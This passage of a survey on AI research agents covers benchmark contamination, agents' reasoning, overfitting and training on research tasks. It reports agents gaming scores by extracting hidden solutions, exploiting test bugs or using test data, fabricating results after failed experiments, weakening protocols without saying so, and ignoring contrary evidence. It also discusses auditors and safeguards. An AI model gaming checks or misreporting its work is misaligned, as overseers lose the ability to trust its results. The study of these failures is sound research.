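Prior knowledge can also make an agent a better scientist. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions about real biological data, with answers that do not depend on a scientist's interpretation. For example, an agent may have to use genetic sequences to identify the virus in a patient's sample, which a separate laboratory test has already confirmed. Panels of up to five experts failed to solve 23 of the questions, and Claude Mythos Preview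 solved 30% of these on average. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved some by combining what it knew about biological mechanisms with analysis of the data, where a human expert would have had to search several databases. Anthropic also found one question on which prior knowledge misled the model.

These successes were often hard to repeat. Of the questions that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it answered correctly in at least four of five attempts on 86% of the easier ones, but on only 44% of those that experts had failed to solve.

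Using prior knowledge is reasonable as long as the agent also reports what the data show. An agent that favors the textbook over its data without saying so will usually be right, but it would fail in the cases that matter most to science, when a correct measurement contradicts what everybody believed.

### How agents reason on the way to an answer

Six months before Zhang and Li's study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) examined the steps that agents take. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Four mainly require the agent to carry out a procedure, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. Three require it to form and test hypotheses: identifying a molecule from its spectra, identifying the ions in a solution, and working out the layout of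 a hidden electrical circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, is in between.

In the ion task, for example, the agent can add reagents, look for solids forming, measure acidity and perform flame tests. A simulation calculates the result of each step from real chemistry. The sample is small, so the agent cannot run every test.

Ríos-García and colleagues measured reasoning in 619 runs (the number is from Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement and so on, then link related steps. A hypothesis with no link to a test counts as untested, and evidence with no link to any later judgement or hypothesis counts as ignored.

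| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored evidence | 68% |
| The agent made a claim that it never tested | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| The agent used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

In one run, an agent obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the correct one, but then guessed structures without using the list. In another, an agent calculated that its proposed molecule should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" but submitted isopropyl ester as its answer.

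Agents did well on procedures and much worse on the hypothesis-driven tasks. On the spectra and ion tasks, an agent's chance of succeeding on every attempt fell below 5% within four to six attempts. Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the first steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps helped agents build a machine learning model, but on the spectra, ion and synthesis tasks, agents improved only when they got nearly the whole solution.

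The 68% figure sounds worse than it is. According to Science News, it counts every run in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, so ignoring a single irrelevant lookup could be enough for a run to count. Ríos-García and colleagues also did not label human scientists' work in the same way, and scientists surely leave some of their measurements unused. The exact rates are uncertain too. In the paper's detailed table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its beliefs after contrary evidence in 41% of runs, but a passage in the appendix gives 4%. The labels seem fairly reliable, since experts agreed with about 96% of those in a sample of 25 runs.

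The study also attributes only 1.5% of the variation in success to the scaffold, compared with 41.4% to the model's reasoning ability. This does not necessarily contradict the large scaffold effect that Nadgir and colleagues found on CORE-Bench, because Ríos-García and colleagues compared only two simple scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the model writes its commands. Their result does not rule out that a more elaborate scaffold would help.

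The three models in the study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are now well behind the best models. Later work suggests that the problem persists in newer models but is shrinking. Li and Ho (2026) found in *GeneBench-Pro* that models often notice a fault in the data but fail to change their analysis. The stronger models did better mainly because they acted on the faults they noticed. The pass rate rose from 4.9% for GPT-5.2 to 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

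Another limitation of reading an agent's reasoning is that the written steps may not be what produced the answer. Science News describes research by computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and others in which models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps could still give correct answers. Testing the agent on changed data avoids this problem because it requires no assumptions about what the text means.

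### Comparing the remedies

Test makers can make questions harder to answer without the data, or make it easier for agents to say that the data are insufficient.

| Remedy | Prevents recall of a published answer? | Prevents use of general knowledge? | Prevents elimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished questions | Yes | No | No |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if the answer is a number |
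| Hidden names | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| An option to abstain | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Ding and colleagues report that researchers increasingly see checkable questions from after a model's training cutoff as the only lasting fix for contamination. Such questions are also useful when a paper's own authors grade the agent's work. But a model can sometimes guess the answer, as it could have guessed PECAM1 even if nobody had published the tendon study. The questions also lose their value once they are public, which is why Li and Ho released only ten of their 129 problems.

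All 129 of those problems use simulated data. This allowed Li and Ho to choose problems in which plausible but wrong analyses give clearly different answers, which is hard to guarantee with real data. But the makers decide what can go wrong in simulated data, whereas a real laboratory can produce faults that nobody thought of. ARIA, a British research funding agency, has explored a more extreme version, in which an agent has to discover invented rules by designing experiments with fictitious instruments. Newly invented rules can't be in a model's training data, but success in discovering them might reveal little about an agent's skill with real instruments.

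Hiding names keeps the real measurements and takes little effort, but it does not always prevent recall. Models still answered one of the ten questions correctly 80% of the time without data, because they recognised the study from its background description and remembered its main finding. Hiding names also stops an agent from using knowledge that a working biologist would rely on, so a high score shows that the agent can analyse data but not that it can combine the analysis with prior knowledge.

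The option to abstain is the easiest to add. When Zhang and Li offered the answer "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents never chose it on the original data, and their accuracy on those data did not fall. On withdrawn data they chose it 57% of the time, and the credit they got for the old answer fell from 77% to 31%. The option helped much less with reversed data, where the credit fell only from 30% to 21%, as expected because reversed data are sufficient to decide the question.

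AI judges can also improve with better instructions. Zhang and Li had two models grade the agents' logs after a reversal. With ordinary instructions, the judges gave a run that followed the data a higher score than one that didn't only 10% to 12% of the time. When the judges were also told that matching the reference answer was not enough, this rose to 83% for one and 73% for the other.

Zhang and Li could measure that improvement only because they had the edited data. They recommend that test makers supply a withdrawn and a reversed version with every question and publish EGA beside ordinary accuracy. This would at least triple the number of runs, and people would have to build and check each edit by hand. It would also work only where a simple statistic determines the answer, which was true of 22 of the 193 questions in BAISBench.

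## Scoring well without doing the research

The agents that named PECAM1 without using the data at least gave the right answer. An agent can also get a high score for work that is wrong, or that it never did. This happens in three main ways:

- The agent exploits a flaw in the scoring. In the lake task, it might find a file that contains the reference answer and submit 0.20 without fitting a line.
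- The agent overfits through many attempts. It tries hundreds of versions of a program and keeps the one with the best score, which is partly just the luckiest.
- The agent reports a result that it never obtained. Its program crashes, and its report gives a plausible number anyway.

Exploiting a flaw or inventing a result is gaming the score, which means raising it without doing what the task was meant to test. Overfitting requires no misconduct, and careful human researchers do it too.

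### Exploiting flaws in the scoring

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks to test how often seven agents would take them. Cheating rates ranged from 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) to 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6), and five of the seven agents cheated more than half the time. Ordinary tasks may offer fewer shortcuts, so these rates do not show how often agents cheat in general.

Gaming a test can make the score almost meaningless. The evaluator METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating.

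A score can also favour the worse program even when nobody cheats, which *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) calls an inversion. For example, a program that forecasts a river's flow might reduce its average error by predicting calm days slightly better while missing most floods. Repeating the test would not help, because the average is accurate but measures the wrong thing. Scoring floods and calm days separately would reveal the problem.

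### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 versions of a program, all with a true score of 80.0. Each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest measured score will be about 81.6, so the agent will report a gain of 1.6 points for a version that is no better than the rest.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected excess is the noise times κ, the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution.

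| Versions tried (K) | κ | Excess with noise of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.6 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of attempts but in direct proportion to the noise. At an accuracy of about 80%, the noise is 0.5 points on a test of 6,400 questions and 2 points on a test of 400. On the smaller test, the best of 1,000 equally good versions would look 6.5 points better than it is.

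A fresh held-out test removes this error. The luck that made one version win on the old questions does not carry over to new ones, so its new score will be 80.0 on average. This works only if the agent has already chosen its final version. If it ran 100 versions on the held-out data and reported the best result, that score would again be too high, by about 1.3 points.

In practice, some versions are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for this case. If the true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the top scorer of 1,000 versions will appear 2.3 points above average, and half of that lead will be real.

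Hu and Tang also measured the effect in small language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. When the models compared rewrites on 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In a later experiment, a newer model started from an already good instruction. Its score on 16 questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while its held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

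A false win can also misdirect later experiments. On one task in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), running the same program twice changed the result more than most of the agents' modifications did. The agents often called such modifications improvements, and 194 of their 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on a false win.

With larger test sets, overfitting from repeated attempts can almost disappear. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), agents made up to several hundred attempts on each of eight datasets and saw only their scores on a validation set, the data used to compare versions during development. The validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and the scores stayed close to those on held-out data throughout.

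Bertran and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the agents' strategies. In 38 of 41 cases, a fresh agent given only the training data and a description of the strategy in at most 32 tokens (roughly 25 words) came close to the original agent's performance or beat it. A description that short has little room for the quirks of thousands of examples. The agents did overfit when they could read the validation data directly and were told to maximise the score at all costs. In that setting, their validation result was more than 10% better than their held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

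### Automating ML for Science

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents could improve the best published machine learning models for scientific tasks, such as forecasting the carbon stored in forests. In a pilot, they gave an agent the papers, code and data for 12 tasks just as the original researchers had released them. The agent gamed the score on five tasks by testing itself on a favourable part of the test data, using test data to choose its model, changing the metric or writing the final outputs into its program. Zhong and colleagues do not assume bad intent, because many of the released projects lacked a clear metric, a fixed division of the data or complete scripts.

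For the main study, they prepared 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks in 11 scientific fields. They first reproduced each published result, then moved the test data to a separate environment. Three agents took part in each run:

- The research agent had 12 hours and eight powerful graphics processors to improve the model, and saw only the training and validation data.
- The scoring agent ran the submitted model on the test data.
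- The auditing agent read the logs and the submitted code, looking for misconduct.

The auditing agent found no gaming in any run. As a check, auditors from three model families reviewed 40 of the runs, and all 120 verdicts agreed. The auditors also caught all five cases of gaming from the pilot, and people agreed with all 15 of the clean reports they sampled. The auditors therefore seem good at catching obvious gaming. It is less certain that they would catch subtle gaming, because their instructions listed the same kinds of cheating the pilot had revealed. Fifteen correct reports are also compatible with an error rate of up to about 18%.

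At least one agent improved on the published model in every benchmark. The average gain was 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.4% for GPT-5.4. Newer models have since overtaken all four. Two very large gains raised the average for Claude Opus 4.6, whose median gain was 5.6%. Taking the best of four agents also exaggerates small gains. On a task about classifying astronomical events, the best agent gained 1.5%, but three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.9%, and a fourth lost 0.3%.

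Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the agents had merely tuned the models' settings, such as the learning rate. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same time and hardware but let it change only those settings.

| Task | Average gain over four unrestricted runs | Gain from tuning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying astronomical events | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Predicting the activity of DNA regions | 6.1% | 2.7% |
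| Removing noise from dark-matter data | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Predicting the properties of mixtures | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Analysing images of Mars | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| Calculating power flow in electricity grids | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Tuning alone achieved only about a tenth of the gain on the last three tasks. Most of the other changes were still familiar engineering. On the Mars task, for example, the agent replaced the original object detector with a more suitable one.

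The power-grid task is an exception. The power flowing into each junction of a grid must equal the power flowing out, and the metric measures any imbalance. The agent trained the model to reduce this imbalance directly. Because the balance is a law of physics, this makes the model's answers more physically accurate, even though training on the metric can be a sign of gaming. The agent found this approach in only two of the four runs, and the gains ranged from 29% to 65%.

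Giving the agents extra instructions to read the literature, use their hardware fully and reconsider their direction every hour raised the average gain from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.4% to 8.1% for GPT-5.4. Zhong and colleagues wrote these instructions after studying the agents' failures on the same benchmarks, and they acknowledge that the benefit may not fully transfer to other benchmarks.

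The study has no human baseline because Zhong and colleagues could not get the right experts for long enough. So, like REE, it does not show whether agents are better researchers than people.

### Results that the agent never obtained

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that a coding agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet based its reported results on synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten machine learning projects. Typically, the agent generated numbers after an experiment failed, even when instructed not to. Human reviewers noticed some of the implausible numbers, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5. An AI judge that could read the code and logs found more. Ten projects and one outdated model are weak evidence of current rates, but later work has found similar problems.

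Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers written by five automated research systems. Each system used Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems. The audit involved rerunning the submitted code, looking for violations of the task's rules, searching for every reference in academic databases and comparing the method described in each paper with its code.

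| System | Scores confirmed | Papers that broke the rules | Invented references | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

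Across the first four systems, the audit confirmed 63% of the scores and found that 42% of the papers described the method used in the submitted program. Not every unconfirmed score was invented. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs failed because the submission lacked files they needed. AI Scientist v2 sometimes reported the score of a different version of its program, in one case 25.39 when the submitted version had scored 22.79. Few of AutoResearchClaw's descriptions matched because it wrote its papers without access to the submitted program's logic.

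Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, the system that came out best, around the same kinds of checks that the audit uses. They also adapted the other systems to the tasks. They acknowledge that AI Scientist v2 was a poor fit for the tasks and should be left out of comparisons on rule-breaking and method descriptions. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that ScientistOne is more reliable in general. The evidence about particular design choices is better. The two systems that invented no references took theirs from database searches, while the two that invented the most relied on the model's memory.

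The audit also missed at least one problem. A DeepScientist program raised its score by rearranging the values in a table, which destroyed the table's meaning. Only two of five AI judges objected, so this did not count as breaking the rules, although AI-Researcher lost a mark for the same trick.

A program can fail without producing an error message. In 30 attempts to reproduce published work, *Beyond Execution* (2026) found that the most common hidden failures were incomplete execution (53.3%) and an experimental protocol that the agent had weakened without saying so (20%). *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes ten cases, confirmed by two experts, in which models claimed to have run calculations that they had not run. These cases came from a search for certain wording, which probably missed others.

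### Which safeguards work, and what they cost

Telling agents not to cheat takes almost no effort but achieves little. On *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that stressed valid methods reduced cheating by only about six percentage points. Other safeguards work better but address different problems.

| Safeguard | Exploited flaws | Overfitting | Invented results | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test data and separate scoring | Prevents many | Reveals it | Prevents invented scores | Preparing each task |
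| Telling the agent only whether it improved | Little effect | Limits it | No effect | Less information for the agent |
| A fresh test of the final version | Reveals some | Removes the average error | No effect | New data |
| Rerunning the submitted code | Little effect | No effect | Reveals invented scores | More computing, some false alarms |
| Auditing the code and logs | Reveals many | Reveals some | Reveals many | Reviewing time, false alarms |

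Sealing the test data takes the most work. Zhong and colleagues started with 497 papers from one conference track and found only ten suitable benchmarks, and two reviewers checked every prepared task. Sealed data can also make a published model look worse. The original researchers on the forest-carbon task had used test data to choose which version of their model to keep. When Zhong and colleagues instead made that choice using a tenth of the training data, which they had set aside, the error rose by 6%, partly because the model had less data to train on.

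A fresh test takes fewer resources. Hu and Tang removed the average bias by testing the first and last instructions on 64 new questions, which used about a tenth of a small run's evaluation budget. Individual estimates were still off by about six points, so measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions. Restricting feedback may take even fewer resources. When Bertran and colleagues told agents only whether each attempt beat their previous best, those agents did at least as well on all eight datasets as agents that saw exact scores.

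Auditors need records of the work as well as the finished paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which half the papers had hidden faults in their methods. Auditors were right 53.7% of the time when they saw only the paper, which is close to chance, and 81.5% of the time when they also saw records of the work. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found the same pattern for leaked test data and selective reporting. Yet when Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems, they found that 83% had public code but only 38% had public random seeds or logs, which are needed to check a run.

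Even when an AI auditor has the code, its false alarms can waste time. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an auditor flagged 61.7% of faulty pieces of scientific code but also 19.8% of correct ones. If one piece in ten were faulty, only about a quarter of its warnings would be right, and someone would have to investigate the rest.

### Would the same agent cheat in real research?

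A clean record in a sealed testbed is poor evidence of honesty elsewhere, because the testbed removes many opportunities to cheat. Zhong and colleagues' pilot is a better guide, since a working scientist's project usually resembles the pilot's untidy code and data more than the prepared tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) concludes that models also cheat outside tests, though results are mixed on whether more capable models do it more often. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents of cheating, overreaching and other misbehaviour. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

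Many exploits depend on a scoring program, and a chemical reaction or a telescope has no such program. An agent that extracts hidden answers from a testbed may have no equivalent shortcut in a laboratory. Selective reporting and invented results are more likely to carry over to real research, because a researcher also has to choose which results to report and what to do when an experiment fails.

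Overfitting is as much a problem in real research as in scored tests, because it is a statistical effect that doesn't depend on the agent's conduct. If a laboratory lets an agent try 1,000 analyses of one dataset, the best result will be inflated, and correcting it with a fresh test may require a new experiment.

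## Training agents on research tasks

To train an agent's model on research tasks, developers often use reinforcement learning from checkable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, a verifier scores the attempts, and an algorithm updates the model to behave more like it did in the successful ones.

### Attempt, check, reward, update

A developer who wanted to train an agent on the lake task would repeat four steps:

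1. The agent attempts the task several times, say eight. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The verifier compares each answer with the reference answer, 0.20.
3. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed.
4. The training algorithm updates the model, making the text of the successful attempts slightly more probable and the text of the failed ones slightly less.

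Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for the update, compares each reward with the average of its group. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The agent doesn't need to be shown how to correct for the new thermometer. Attempts in which it reads the maintenance log will pass more often, so the model gradually becomes more likely to read it.

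If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. An agent that solves a task 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, so most of the computing would be wasted. *ResearchGym* therefore did not train agents on its tasks, which only the leading models could do at all.

Checking can also take a lot of computation. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose ways of making a small language model learn faster. Another model turned each idea into code, which ran for 25 minutes on eight graphics processors. The reward increased as the small model's error fell, and was zero if the code failed. Each update required testing 128 ideas, which took up to 427 processor-hours, and training lasted 68 rounds.

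### One reward for a long project

An agent may take thousands of actions in a research project before it gets a result, and a single reward at the end does not show which of them helped. By default, GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. If a project has 50 steps, the agent does each one correctly 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, only 36% of attempts will succeed. GRPO makes every step in the failed attempts less likely, even though nearly all of those steps were correct.

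*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) reports this effect in a simulation of household chores. Agents trained with GRPO succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that needed at most four actions, but only 53.5% of those that needed more than seven. During training, between 39% and 47% of attempts partly succeeded but received the same zero reward as complete failures. Giving credit for intermediate milestones raised the success rate by 26% on the shortest tasks and 74% on the longest, relative to ordinary GRPO. However, somebody has to know the milestones, which is easier for a household chore than for an unsolved research problem.

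*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for the individual step, in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's choice was at that step. The method needs no extra attempts or model calls.

Hughes and other researchers at the company Inherent used an AI judge to assign credit when training Faraday, an agent with 27 billion parameters, to reproduce figures from machine learning papers. Faraday gets a paper with one figure removed and has an hour to produce its own version, using a seventh of a graphics processor. It can delegate the programming to a much larger OpenAI model. The judge grades the whole attempt against a rubric and gives each turn a weight, which multiplies that turn's share of the update. The weights average 1 after accounting for turn length, so they shift credit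 between turns without making the update larger.

When the researchers removed these weights late in training, performance collapsed after about 50 updates. But Faraday had trained for its first 489 updates with equal credit for every turn and no collapse, so the weights are not always necessary.

Developers can also lengthen the tasks gradually. Faraday started with 30 minutes per task and later got 60. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) first trained their agent to imitate thousands of a stronger model's attempts at tasks made from papers, then used reinforcement learning in stages, each with a longer time limit.

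### The argument for training on science

shash42, in *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence* (2025), argues that learning to do science could be what makes AI superintelligent, whereas most people think of science as something a superintelligent AI would be used for. The argument has four steps:

1. Language models became general by training on huge amounts of varied text, so the next advance needs an equally broad source of training, not a collection of narrow tasks.
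2. Science demands five abilities that the models of 2025 lacked: planning and carrying out long projects, adapting to new findings, reasoning about uncertainty, learning from few examples, and exploring out of curiosity.
3. Science is also unusually suitable for training, because its literature is large and open, its results are easier to verify than to find, and its culture values the truth.
4. Training AI systems to make discoveries would therefore build the missing abilities.

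The first step is plausible, but papers would have to be turned into research tasks, whereas internet text was ready to use. shash42 concedes that a paper leaves out most of the failed attempts and reveals its main insight at the start, so a model learns little about research by predicting the paper's next word.

The second step depends on whether training rewards the abilities that science requires. A scientist needs all five over a career, but an agent in training needs only those that raise its reward on the tasks it gets. If every task starts afresh, for example, training doesn't reward the agent for learning to build on its earlier findings.

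In the study by Si and colleagues, training raised the average reward but not the best, and the model explored less. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas in a round were versions of the same two simple changes, compared with 119 by the end. The model's reasoning also became shorter, probably because ideas that came with long reasoning tended to be complicated and their code failed more often. On a second problem, improving a method for teaching a model mathematics, the average score rose from 25% to 34%, still below the unmodified method's 48%. Failed code counted as zero, which lowered the average, but a scientist who wanted one good idea would have gained little from the training.

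According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this narrowing comes from maximising the average reward and would happen even with perfect exploration. Suppose two ideas are equally good, but the model proposes one 60% of the time and the other 30%. The algorithm reinforces every proposal equally, so the first idea gets twice as much reinforcement and becomes still more common. The paper's remedy is to scale rewards so that rarer outcomes count for more. Rewarding discoveries does not by itself teach a model to explore, though Si and colleagues trained on one problem at a time, and the varied training that shash42 has in mind might cause less narrowing.

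The evidence on long projects is more favourable. After training on tasks of up to an hour, Faraday did better on average than Claude Opus 4.8 on eight reproductions with time limits of up to eight hours, and did better on five of the eight. However, each agent attempted each task only once, and nobody had compared the judge's grades with human opinion on projects of that size.

The three properties in the third step vary a lot between fields. The literature is large, and Hughes estimates that three machine learning conferences alone could supply 36,000 figure-reproduction tasks a year. Verification is easy for a formal proof and hard for most other results. An agent trained on scientists' problems does not automatically acquire their culture of truth-seeking. For example, while Si and colleagues were building their system, models several times changed the program to give it access to the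 words it was supposed to predict.

shash42 admits that much of this is unsolved. Most science needs people or laboratories, where feedback is slow. Even research that runs entirely on computers would need orders of magnitude more computing than training does now, and rewards based only on the final outcome will not be enough. It is also unclear how to turn papers into tasks, or what the training process would look like.

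### Scientist World

Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, offer a way to turn papers into tasks without human help. Their collection, Scientist World, contains 1,000 environments, each made from an AI paper. Agents build an environment in four stages:

1. A reproducer implements the paper's method and repeats its main result, usually on a smaller scale.
2. A designer writes the research question and the rules, chooses the metrics, and prepares one visible and one hidden set of tests.
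3. A packager makes sure that everything runs on other machines.
4. A verifier, which took no part in the building, looks for errors and leaks.

In one of the papers, a simple function called Dynamic Tanh replaces the normalization layer, a standard component of neural networks. The reproducer cut the experiment down to a small model and 50 kinds of image. The task is to find out whether such networks can train stably and accurately with their usual normalization removed or replaced, without using larger models or extra data. Dynamic Tanh does not appear in the instructions. The verifier found that the scoring code loaded the reproduced model, which would have revealed the method, and moved that code elsewhere.

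In "improve" mode, an agent gets the paper's method and tries to do better. In "innovate" mode, the method folder is empty, though the model may have memorized the paper in training. The agent can test its program on the visible set as often as it likes. When it finishes, the system locks the program before bringing in the hidden tests. A score of 0 matches the reproduced method, and 100 is typical of a leading model.

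On ten of the cheaper environments, agents beat the reproduced method in 84% of attempts in improve mode and 74% in innovate mode. Lu and colleagues describe the 74% figure as surpassing human researchers, but the agents were compared with an AI-built, usually smaller version of the human researchers' method. The automatic check allows a reproduction's main result to differ from the published one by up to a factor of two, or by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some reproductions may therefore be easier to beat than the original work.

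Lu and colleagues then used records of these attempts to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, to propose research ideas. They first trained it to imitate the reasoning and ideas in 1,000 examples. They then used GRPO to reinforce or discourage 1,500 ideas that agents had already tried, based on each idea's measured results. In the final test, Qwen3-8B proposed one idea for each of ten new papers, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the ideas.

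| Stage of training | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41 | 51 |
| After imitation | 84 | 63 |
| After GRPO | 106 | 90 |

The trained model's ideas roughly matched those of the leading models on the median paper. The test used one idea for each of ten papers, so chance could account for some of the gain, and it is hard to tell whether imitation or GRPO helped more. Imitation added most of the improvement in the median, while GRPO added most of it in the mean. The untrained model's ideas also scored well above 0, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol contributed much of the performance.

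### Does the improvement carry over?

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that researchers mostly test trained agents on tasks like those in training. It is therefore often unclear what the agents can do on other kinds of tasks, though some studies of research agents have tested this.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. The team used AI to extract research goals and ten-item rubrics from papers, and a fixed copy of the original model graded each plan. Only the grader had access to the rubric, which made grading easier than planning. Plans soon grew longer because a longer plan covers more of a rubric, so the team set a strict length limit.

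Experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of machine learning goals. The method also works for medicine, where agents cannot safely learn by trial and error. But nobody carried out the plans. Si and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI-generated ideas looked convincing but failed when people tried them.

*SciAgentGym* (2026) trained models on examples of scientific tool use. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) trained an agent to choose settings for expensive experiments by practising on cheap ones. The larger models in its test were different sizes from those in training, so the agent could not simply reuse the settings that had worked before.

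| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | One AI research problem | The same problem | Higher average, no better best idea |
| Lu and colleagues | Ideas for AI papers | Ten other AI papers | Median score rose from 41 to 106 |
| Hughes | 242 figures from machine learning papers | 68 figures from papers that apply AI to science | Beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks |
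| Goel and colleagues | Research goals from one domain | Goals from other domains | Plans improved there too |
| *SciAgentGym* | Tools from one science | Tools from other sciences | Scores rose |
| *SciAgentGym* | Web search, calendars and other general tools | Scientific tools | Score fell by 4.9 points |

Skills learned on one kind of research evidently can help with another, though the two kinds are mostly similar. The papers in Faraday's test include work on molecules and materials, but the task is still to train and evaluate a machine learning model. None of these results shows that an agent has become better at anything outside research, which is what shash42's conclusion requires.

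The grading may also be unreliable. Faraday's average lead over Claude Opus 4.8 on the 68 tasks was 6%, but the rubric-based judge that measured this lead had also supplied Faraday's rewards. Part of the lead may therefore come from Faraday learning what the judge rewards. Where this judge and a simpler one disagreed, human experts agreed with the rubric-based judge 63% of the time, not significantly better than chance. In a second study, experts ranked Faraday above both competitors in 29 of 41 comparisons, but the comparisons only covered cases where the judge had already given Faraday a clear lead. The two studies show that the judge is often right about large differences, but they don't establish whether experts would prefer Faraday's work on average.

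Faraday, a small model, outperformed a large one with help from GPT-5.5, which wrote code for it. Training probably taught Faraday to direct that work better. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times in response to the judge's feedback closed little of the gap.

### Faster progress where answers are easy to check

If checkable rewards drive progress, AI should improve fastest at tasks with easily checked answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability: a general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Models that reason at length before answering, which appeared in 2024, improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

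The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. AI companies have focused on these areas, and a program can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine learning code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. That would fit shash42's claim that models lack the ability to learn from few attempts, and suggests that training on other checkable tasks does not automatically teach this ability. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

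The timing does not establish that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, because companies also began letting models use more computing per answer at about the same time. Epoch AI had few suitable tests from other fields, so its results do not show whether progress there sped up too.

### Keeping the test separate

When developers train an agent on a testbed, its score may rise only because it has learned the answers to particular tasks or the preferences of a particular judge. Faraday beat both competitors on 73% of its training tasks but on 60% of the new ones. Memorisation may not explain the whole difference, because the new tasks also came from different fields. Still, only the 60% figure is evidence of how well the agent does work it has not practised.

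Developers can keep several things separate, and each separation reveals a different problem.

| Kept out of training | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Some of the data in each task | A program that works only on the data the agent saw |
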